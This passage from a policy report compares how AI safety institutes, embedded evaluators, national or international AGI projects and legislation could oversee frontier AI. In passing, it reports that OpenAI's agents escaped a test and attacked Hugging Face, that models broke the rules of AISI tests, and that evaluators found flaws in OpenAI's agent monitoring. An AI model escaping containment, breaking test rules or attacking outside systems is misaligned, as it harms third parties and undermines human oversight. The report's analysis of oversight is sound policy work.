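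Joint tests help explain why institutes get different results. An institute that allows a model ten attempts at a task will record a higher success rate than one that allows a single attempt. The two institutes might then seem to disagree about the model when they only followed different rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained about the lack of common standards between the British and American institutes, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*.

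AISI's free testing software, Inspect, makes it easier to run the same evaluation in different places. Several national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. But a mistake in shared software could affect everyone's results. The members should agree on how to record and report tests but keep some tests of their own.

### Embedded evaluators

An outside tester normally sees a finished or nearly finished model. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and may also see how it trained the model, what went wrong and whether managers ignored warnings. The evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 were supposed to have access similar to employees'.

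The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August for a pilot review of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, which the company could redact. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

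On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had moved into its offices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes their access as close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its views on the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic may remove only narrow categories of information. METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

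OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Their work is more limited than METR's at Anthropic, as the table shows.

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged legal advice or routine access to model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company | Four months; cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
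| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of them is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI reportedly fired them over improper sharing of information with outside evaluators, so they have their own dispute with the company.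 But the restrictions they object to appear in the terms that OpenAI and the evaluators have published.

Financial ties can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Anthropic is paying Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish.

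Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for public authorities with legal powers, and the bank cannot make them leave. Safety institutes could bring AI oversight closer to this model by placing their own staff in AI companies. The institutes could also compare practices across developers and use classified intelligence about foreign threats, which a nonprofit would rarely see.

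### With private developers

When companies build frontier AI, a safety institute's main weakness is that its access to models depends on their goodwill. Its access also depends on the companies' home government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to other leading models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

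Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days. British ministers never confirmed that it had lost access more widely. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but that a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

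When access is voluntary, a company may be more candid with testers because they cannot punish it, and it gets free help finding security problems. AISI has tested more than 30 frontier systems without legal powers, which is better access than many people would have expected. But a company or a foreign government can withdraw that access just when a model is most worrying.

Legislators should therefore guarantee access. Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, is a limited start. It asks participating developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected "trusted partners". The order focuses on hacking abilities, and participation is voluntary. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finished the voluntary testing framework on 3 August but did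 not publish the document or its measures.

A law could use the same 30 days but cover biological risks, loss of control and powerful models in internal use. It should entitle the institute to versions without safeguards and to the training records it needs to investigate suspicious results. The delay would matter commercially. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and 30 days is around two-fifths of that interval. The delay would do less commercial harm if the institute worked alongside the company during its final tests.

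Someone also needs the power to delay a release when the results are bad or the tests are incomplete. It would be better to give this power to a regulator than to the institute, because the testers could then report what they found without defending the economic effects of a delay, and companies might remain more open with them. But officials can ignore an adviser, as they seem to have done with CAISI in June, so the law should require the regulator to respond to the institute's findings within a few days and publish its reasons, apart from classified details.

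Britain cannot secure early access to AI models through legislation alone. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but the American government could still stop a company from sending the model to London before its release. AISI can best protect its access by doing work that American agencies and companies would not want to lose, such as finding vulnerabilities they had overlooked.

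### Inside a national project

In a national project, the government would already have the models, so the institute would no longer need a company's permission to test them. It would need security clearances and protection from the project's leaders. CAISI has made some progress toward clearances, because its agreements allow it to test models in classified facilities. But it is poorly protected from political pressure. Within one year, it lost two directors and stopped publishing its assessments.

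The Atomic Energy Commission is the closest American precedent. Congress created it in 1946 to take over the work of the Manhattan Project. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the commission responsible for both encouraging the new industry and regulating its safety, two jobs that often conflicted.

The conflict affected what the commission studied and what it told the public. Its regulators depended on its reactor development division for much of their safety research, and that division gave priority to a new type of reactor. In 1957 the commission published an estimate that a very bad accident could kill 3,400 people. An update in the mid-1960s produced a much higher figure, which the commission kept from the public until 1973.

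In the early 1970s, small-scale experiments raised doubts about the emergency systems meant to cool an overheating reactor. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the Atomic Energy Commission's own experts testified that they shared these doubts and had felt discouraged from expressing them. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian reactor safety, while a separate agency, later absorbed into the Energy Department, took over development and weapons.

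The AEC had first tried a smaller reform in 1961, when it separated its regulatory staff from the managers who promoted nuclear power, but both groups still answered to the same commissioners. A safety office inside a national AGI project would have the same weakness, because its staff would answer to leaders whose main job was to build the AI.

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency already helps set the secret threshold for dangerous hacking ability and then decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that no qualified outsider can catch mistakes in this process. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that already have secure sites and take no money from AI developers. This would work well while companies build the models,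 but in a national project run by the Pentagon, the centres would be judging the work of the department that pays them.

The 1974 split also left out the part of the nuclear industry most like a military AGI project. Nuclear weapons plants continued to regulate much of their own safety, largely in secret, and several badly polluted the surrounding land. Congress did not create an independent safety board for them until 1988, and the board can recommend changes but not order them. In 1989, federal agents raided the Rocky Flats weapons plant near Denver over suspected environmental crimes. A law that gave an independent institute authority over civilian AI but exempted classified work could repeat this mistake.

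Congress should put the institute outside the project, with its own budget and a duty to report to cleared members of both parties. It should also stop the project's leaders from deciding who may inspect them, because a director could otherwise remove a troublesome inspector by withdrawing a security clearance. Another agency could handle the inspectors' clearances and let them appeal to a panel outside the project. Clearing a large team can take many months, so this work should begin before any project exists.

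### In an international project

An international project could turn the institutes into a shared inspectorate. Each member would send security-cleared specialists to a permanent team with access to the project's models and training records. The team would judge whether the project was following its own rules, while the treaty's verification system would check for secret projects elsewhere. The network's joint tests would be useful practice, though its members have so far worked on a much smaller scale and mostly with models that a company chose to share.

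The main difficulty would be agreeing on what the tests showed. Suppose two teams each have a 70% chance of detecting a dangerous ability, and their mistakes are independent. If one warning is enough to stop training, the project has a 91% chance of catching the danger. If both teams have to agree, the chance falls to 49%. But if each team wrongly raises the alarm 10% of the time, stopping on one warning would halt training unnecessarily in 19% of cases, compared with 1% if both had to agree.

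The members should choose this rule before they know which country a decision will favour. A sensible arrangement would let any one team order a short halt but require wider agreement to extend it. The calculation also depends on the teams being independent, because two teams using the same tests and software would probably miss the same dangers.

Countries would also have reason to keep their tests secret from each other. A good test of hacking or biological skills may contain dangerous information, and a country that saw the questions in advance could prepare the model for them. Each country could bring sealed tests to the project's own servers, run them under joint supervision and share the scores. If the scores differed greatly, a small group from several countries could examine the questions.

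Britain wants to be an "honest broker" between other countries, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI is well suited to this because it has strong technical staff and belongs to neither AI superpower. They want it to work with ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, on ways to verify AI agreements or trace what agents do. This role is useful whether or not a project ever starts. But Britain is a close American ally, and the September episode showed how much AISI depends on Washington. China might accept British methods but insist on its own inspectors.

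### During a stall

If AI seemed to stop improving, an institute's first job would be to find out whether it really had. Public benchmarks would be a poor guide, because models soon reach the maximum score and the questions leak into training data. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), NIST introduced a platform in July 2026 that grades models in selected areas on data reserved for the purpose. An institute could use such data to repeat the same kinds of test for years, adding harder questions before the old ones become too easy.

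A safety institute should not announce a stall too soon. In AISI's tests through mid-2025, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete doubled about every eight months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 1.7 in six months and 2.8 in a year. If each measurement could be wrong by a factor of two, six months without measured improvement would be weak evidence of a stall. After a year without improvement, the institute could be more confident that progress had slowed.

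The institute would also need to keep testing old models with new scaffolds, because these can make an unchanged model more capable. It should also keep its access to unreleased models, because a company might use a breakthrough internally for months while its public products barely improved.

A stall at the frontier could make misuse easier. If developers of open-weight models kept working, they might catch up with the best closed models within a year. Anyone could then download the models most capable of hacking and remove their safeguards. The institutes would have fewer new models to examine, but they should spend more time studying cheap copies of existing models, how criminals use them, and whether hospitals, banks and utilities can defend themselves.

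Finance ministries would probably see this period as a chance to save money. CAISI's regular budget stayed at $10 million for three years while AI was advancing quickly, so it could easily be cut once public interest faded. A government could protect a core team with funding fixed for five years and let the rest of the budget vary with the workload. The team would maintain the tests, preserve old models and records for comparison, and train new evaluators.

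Safety institutes might at least find it easier to recruit in a slump. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that AI evaluators could easily earn more in the private sector. That would be less true if AI development stalled.

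## Policies compared across the scenarios

Governments have to choose most of their AI policies before they know who will build AGI, or whether progress will stall first. Some policies would be worth having in any scenario, others would help in only one, and a few would help in one but do harm in another.

### The eight cases side by side

The table covers five cases that happened and three sets of proposals that nobody has carried out. For the proposals, the last column gives the main problem they leave unsolved.

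| Case | Who decided | Who could say no | What outsiders could see | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private development, 2023–2026 | Company executives | No American official before a release; courts afterwards | Published safety policies, and incidents that companies or victims disclosed | OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face |
| The Pentagon and Anthropic | The president and the defense secretary | Anthropic, by refusing the terms; the courts, months later | Court records, but not the full contracts or the export order | Officials used laws written for other purposes, and two courts disagreed about the result |
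| Public ownership (proposed) | Congress, the president and company boards would | Any of the three | One bill in full; other talks through leaks and interviews | Unsolved: how a government would regulate companies it profits from |
| National project (proposed) | The president and the project's director would | Congress, by withholding money; researchers, by resigning | Very little, apart from a few people with clearances | Unsolved: how to stop a president from misusing the project |
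| International project (proposed) | Member governments would, with the US dominant in several plans | Other members, depending on the voting rules | Whatever the terms let members inspect | Unsolved: how to check that nobody trains powerful AI in secret |
| AI winters | Research funders, then investors | Hardly anyone | Official reviews, but little of the progress made under other names | Funders cut training and basic research along with disappointing projects |
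| 2026 fall in AI shares | Investors and lenders | Nobody | Share prices, but not how much demand came from outside the industry | Confidence in AI profits, while models kept improving |
| Safety institutes | Companies, on access; governments, on budgets and staff | Companies and the White House could refuse access; the institutes could not stop a release | AISI's studies; no model assessments from CAISI since June 2026 | AISI missed a new Anthropic model; CAISI lost two directors in a year |

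People who could see a danger often lacked the power to act on it. AISI watched five models break the rules of its tests but could not have delayed any of them. California's attorney general could sue OpenAI, but he says the company told his office little that was not already public. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes a report arguing that Washington will depend on the companies' assurances until it can assess advanced AI itself. Better testing would solve only part of this problem, because CAISI's work seems to have had little influence on June's export order against Anthropic.

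Government ownership would give some officials more access to the models but leave everyone else with less. However, eight cases are too few to establish a rule, and most of them are American. The three proposals may also look better than the rest only because they haven't been implemented yet.

### Policies that help in every scenario

Incident reporting, whistleblower protection, independent testing and more technical staff would be useful in all three scenarios. In each, someone outside the project needs to know when a model escapes a test. That might be a regulator, cleared members of Congress or a partner government. During a stall, incident reports would mostly concern misuse of existing models.

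Legislators would have to draft laws that still work if the government takes over AI development. A reporting duty that applied only to "AI companies" would lapse if a government department took over their work, but a duty on anyone who trains or runs a powerful model would still apply. A law that protected whistleblowers only when they contacted the executive branch would be of little use inside a project run by that branch.

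*The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, uses the think tank's scenarios to argue for more technical experts throughout government, policy processes that adapt quickly, and forecasts with specific numbers. It also warns that the EU may have committed to some rules too early. That risk is smaller for reporting and testing requirements, because officials can revise a form or a test much more easily than a licensing system.

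Congress is already considering some of these policies. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting and continuous independent evaluation of frontier models among the leading proposals. In early December, lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to include in a final bill or whether federal rules should override state ones.

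### Policies for one scenario

A rule on releasing models is useful while companies own them. It would be less useful in a national project, where the officials enforcing it would answer to the same president as the people they were supposed to restrain. Voting and withdrawal terms matter mainly in an international project, and bailout terms mainly in a financial slump.

Legislators can prepare for these scenarios by passing rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs. For example, a ban on using a national project's models for mass surveillance of Americans could take effect when the government begins directing a frontier training run. Passing such rules in advance would be difficult. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in their essay *Radical Optionality* that Congress passed only 27 bills in 2023 that became law. A single bill could contain several of these rules, but Congress would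 have to define the triggering events carefully. Otherwise an administration could avoid the limits by calling its project a series of ordinary contracts.

### Policies that can backfire

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh discusses five policies that might do more harm than good. Most of his doubts about them come from comparing a race between the United States and China with an agreement between the two countries.

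| Policy | How it could help | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres secure against foreign states | Makes it much harder to steal models | Hides progress from rivals, and gives developers more reason to race because they expect to keep what they build |
| Preparing to sabotage Chinese data centres | Could give the US a lead to bargain with | China might protect its sites better or attack first |
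| Export controls on AI chips | Deny China computing power in a short race | Encourage smuggling and Chinese chipmaking, so an agreement becomes harder to verify |
| Export controls on chipmaking equipment | Delay China's own chip industry | May speed up China's equipment industry in the long run |
| A Manhattan Project for AI | Could end the race between American companies | Concentrates power, and the government may run it badly |

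Several of these policies would make racing more attractive to the United States. Suppose, for illustration, that a deal is worth 6 points to each country, while racing is worth 4 to the United States and 2 to China, so both prefer the deal. If an American policy raises the value of racing to 7 for the United States and lowers it to 0 for China, China wants the deal more but the United States no longer wants it. They could still agree on terms worth 8 to the United States and 4 to China, but China might refuse such unequal terms on principle. Whether the policy helps therefore depends on which country was reluctant to make a deal.

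The effect of emergency powers over companies also depends on the scenario. An official could use them to stop a dangerous private model within hours, but a president in charge of a national project could use them to close its last independent competitor.

### "Radical Optionality" in the four futures

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while preparing to regulate competently later. They assume that within ten years AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, though nobody knows what form this would take. They also assume that such a technology would need some government oversight and that the institutions for it take years to build. They mainly propose reporting and transparency rules, whistleblower protection, a permanent and better-funded CAISI, security standards for model weights, and faster hiring. They would also keep state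 laws in place until a federal rule can replace them.

The plan suits the **private scenario** best. It would place little burden on companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked Biden's AI order. Winter and Bullock also recommend letting an agency update the definition of a frontier model. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but a few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on one whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

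Winter and Bullock would wait to regulate until the need is clear, but they give no general test for when that is. Three months after their essay appeared, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the federal government responded with a voluntary accord. The "if-then" rules they suggest would help if Congress named the triggers in advance, such as an agent breaking into an outside company.

**National.** Winter and Bullock argue that a government project would go better if officials already had good information and qualified staff. That is plausible, but they rely on Congress and the White House to restrain overzealous regulators, and if the White House ran the project, only Congress would be left to do so. They recognise the danger of concentrated power, and cite the Anthropic dispute to explain why their list omits expanded emergency powers. They also suggest barring officials from using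 AI systems that fail to refuse illegal orders in tests, which would be more important in this scenario than in any other.

**International.** Sharing test results with allies would be good preparation for a joint project. But the plan contains almost nothing on verifying what China is doing, and it opposes a treaty banning frontier development. A government that followed only this plan would enter negotiations with capable evaluators but no way to count chips.

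**Stalled.** The Government Office for Science expects that AI could cause significant harm through cyberattacks or misused science even without dramatic improvement, so governments would still need testers and incident reports. Winter and Bullock therefore concede too much when they say that most of their policies would be redundant if progress levelled off and transformative AI were clearly not coming.

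The plan's budget is the part that fits a stall least. Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited money on preparation, reasoning that even a 5% chance of helping with such an important transition would justify the cost many times over. But the same argument supports nearly any measure that might help, so a government can't use it to choose among them. Skilled staff are also limited, and an institute with 50 good evaluators has to decide what they will test, however large its budget.

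### The AI Futures priorities in the four futures

Marsh was a visiting fellow at Constellation, an AI safety research centre, when he wrote his post. It is not an official position of the AI Futures Project, although most of its employees tentatively agree with it. He sorts possible strategies into four plans:

- In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down and verify that the other is doing so.
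- In Plan B, the US government builds a lead of at least a year without such an agreement, then uses that time for safety research.
- In Plan C, companies race, and at least one leader worries enough about safety to slow down later.
- In Plan D, companies race and the leader is unconcerned.

Plans C and D are versions of the private scenario. Plan B involves much more government control and could become a national project. Plan A is an international agreement, though it does not require joint ownership. None of the plans covers a technical or financial stall.

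Marsh considers Plan A by far the safest but also the least likely. His two early priorities are to help the government understand AI and to make an agreement easier to verify. He has most confidence in three measures: a congressional committee, a chip registry, and a way to let data centres run existing models without training new ones.

A joint select committee of Congress would spend about two years investigating how close the companies were to rapid, self-accelerating AI progress. It could issue subpoenas and handle classified information. In the private scenario, it would give Congress some of the facts that companies can now withhold. In a national project, it could be one of the few outside checks, provided the statute gave it access to the project, but its two-year term could expire just as the project began. Members who had studied verification could help the Senate judge a treaty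 with China. In a stall, the committee would have less to investigate but would cost very little.

A congressional select committee on AI has support among Democrats. Senator Ben Ray Luján proposed one in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper made a similar proposal in November and that Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint committee. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) argues for a joint committee because of the danger of AI that automates AI research. But Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense". Future committee chairs such as Ron Wyden and Bernie Sanders,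 who would have to give up some influence to a select committee, had not committed themselves.

Under a **chip registry**, the government would record the location and owner of every AI chip above a certain computing power. Marsh thinks the government could start at home by using its existing authority to demand information from industry, and could use intelligence agencies to find large data centres abroad. The registry would be most valuable in an international agreement. In the private scenario, it would show regulators which companies could train a large model, but not what they were training. In a slump, it would help officials track chips that bankrupt companies sold.

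The registry is riskier in the national scenario, because an administration that wanted to seize the supply of chips could use it to find them. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the records to an independent agency and limiting their use.

The Commerce Department took a small step towards such a registry on 16 November. Its new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that the supplier knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. American companies receiving chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need no licence but must report monthly. Exporters are also expected to keep records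 of how foreign data centres check their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These records could help investigators trace chips, but they do not cover chips in the United States or those made by Chinese companies.

**Inference-only data centres.** Marsh wants public money for equipment that would let data centres run approved models (inference) but not train new ones. The government would test the equipment at small American sites, then require new data centres to be ready to convert quickly to inference-only use. Companies would have less reason to oppose a pause because they could keep serving customers during it.

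This would be useful in an international agreement or a pause ordered by one government, but it would do little in a private or national race. It would also do nothing about a stall caused by failing methods or scarce money. The engineering is uncertain because reinforcement learning involves a great deal of inference, and the equipment would have to detect or block the step that changes the model. Even then, developers could make an approved model more capable by giving it better tools.

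### A worked example with invented scores

A simple calculation can show how a policy's value depends on how likely each scenario is. Suppose a government can afford only one of three policies: a release rule for companies, a standing public evaluator, or a large purchase of computing power for public use. The scores below run from 0 (useless) to 10 (very useful). The scores and probabilities are invented.

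| Policy | Private | National | International | Stalled | Expected score, first weights | Expected score, second weights | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release rule | 9 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6.15 | 5.40 | 6 |
| Public evaluator | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6.05 | 6.05 | 3 |
| Public computing power | 3 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 3.75 | 3.85 | 6 |

The first set of weights gives the private future a 60% chance, the national 20%, the international 5% and the stalled 15%. A policy's expected score is the sum of its scores in the four futures, each multiplied by the chance of that future. The release rule's expected score is 5.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 6.15, slightly higher than the evaluator's.

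A policy's regret is the gap between its score and the best policy's score in a given future. If a national project began, the release rule would score 2 and public computing power would score 8, so the release rule's regret would be 6. The evaluator's largest regret is 3, which occurs if companies stay in charge. A government that wanted above all to avoid a bad mistake would choose the evaluator, even though its expected score is slightly lower.

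With the second set of weights, 50% private, 25% national, 5% international and 20% stalled, the evaluator now leads the release rule by 6.05 to 5.4. The lead switches when the probability of the private future is about 59%, if the other three futures keep their proportions from the first set. Nobody can estimate that probability so precisely. A small change in the scores could also reverse the result. With the first weights, the evaluator would win if it scored 6.2 instead of 6 in the private future.

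The example shows why officials should test how sensitive a ranking is before relying on it, and why a policy that is not the best in the most likely future can still be a sensible choice. It cannot show that a real evaluator is better than a real release rule, because its numbers are invented. It also gives a point the same value in every future, although a safety measure might matter far more in a national race than in a slump, where less is at stake.

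Real governments can also combine policies. A release rule would need someone competent to test the models, so it may not reach its score of 9 without an evaluator. A government could start with the evaluator and add a release rule later, but the calculation treats the choice as final.

### Signs that one scenario is giving way to another

The Government Office for Science advises policymakers to work out in advance what to monitor to tell which scenario is approaching. It also warns that one scenario can turn into another, so policymakers should look for changes in who controls the models rather than wait for a formal announcement.

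A government shareholding is a weak sign of a move towards a national project. Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports that Bessent objected to Trump's idea of a stake in Nvidia. Even with a minority stake, the government could not direct Nvidia's customers to merge their research. Stronger signs would be an order moving chips from several developers to one, researchers from rival companies moving to a single secure site, or Congress appropriating tens of billions of dollars for frontier training. Another would be a growing gap between the models government agencies use and those anyone else can buy.

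The leadership of the Super Intelligence Force is an ambiguous sign. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that its two leaders are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. An intelligence chief might favour secrecy and central control, while the commission usually regulates private companies. The Force's recommendations will be better evidence than its leadership.

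**Towards an international project.** Inspectors from one country entering another's data centres would be a much better sign of cooperation than summits or hotlines, as would a written limit on training or a shared chip registry. Rivals often use summits and hotlines, so both are compatible with a race. To identify a joint project rather than just an agreement, officials should look for shared budgets and voting rules.

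The best evidence that AGI development is heading towards a stall would be about a year of flat results, from several developers, on tests whose questions had stayed secret. Falling share prices are poor evidence, as autumn 2026 showed, but cancelled chip orders could warn of slower progress a year or two ahead.

The first signs of a deliberate pause would appear in Congress. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) describes a House bill that would halt the training of systems at or above 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. AP cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But Trump would probably veto such a bill, so the number of Republican supporters is a better sign than the polls of whether it will become law. If it passed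 into law, delays in staffing the department would extend the pause, which might last much longer than the bill's supporters intended.

If AGI development recovered from a stall, developers would probably notice before the public did. Early signs could include a rise in electricity use at idle data centres, a sudden improvement in unreleased models, or a company moving its chips from serving customers to research. Officials would see the last two only if they had kept their access to the companies.

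### Can preparing for a scenario bring it about?

Planning for a national project could make one more likely. A president can start one more easily once the government has a large computing centre, researchers with security clearances and a legal plan for taking over private laboratories. Winter and Bullock discuss a milder version of this objection, that officials with stronger tools may look for reasons to use them. The Government Office for Science likewise tells policymakers to ask whether their own proposal makes certain scenarios more likely.

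The scoring method above can hide this effect. Suppose that buying public computing power moved 10 percentage points of probability from the private future to the national one. With the first weights, the purchase's expected score would rise from 3.75 to 4.25, because public computing power is more useful in a national project. The purchase would score higher because it had made a national project more likely, even if people would have preferred to avoid one. Officials therefore need to judge how good each future is, as well as how useful a policy would be in it.

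Winter and Bullock reply that a lack of preparation is dangerous too. If a government with few experts and no suitable laws suddenly decided AI was an emergency, it might throw together a centralised project for lack of a better option. The Anthropic dispute partly supports them, since officials relied on powers that Congress created for foreign saboteurs and weapons exports. But it also shows that officials will misuse the powers they have, so giving them more is not obviously safer.

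Marsh accepts that hiring AI experts could help a president take control of the industry. He considers this a minor risk, partly because he thinks the United States is fairly resistant to coups. He wrote this in 2025, before the administration tried to punish Anthropic for its public criticism, and that episode is a reason to take the risk more seriously.

The objection that preparing for a scenario makes it more likely is strongest against preparations that bring the scenario closer without making it safer, such as a huge government data centre with no agreed purpose. It is weaker against limits that would apply only if the scenario arrived. For example, a law requiring independent inspectors in any national project might make the idea of such a project seem more respectable, but it would also make the project harder to abuse.

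Predictions of a stall can also help cause one. If a safety institute announced that AI progress had stopped, investors might withdraw money that would have kept it going. The institute could reduce this risk by publishing the same measurements on fixed dates every year, with their margins of error. Investors could then see a disappointing result as one in a series and would have less reason to treat it as an official verdict.
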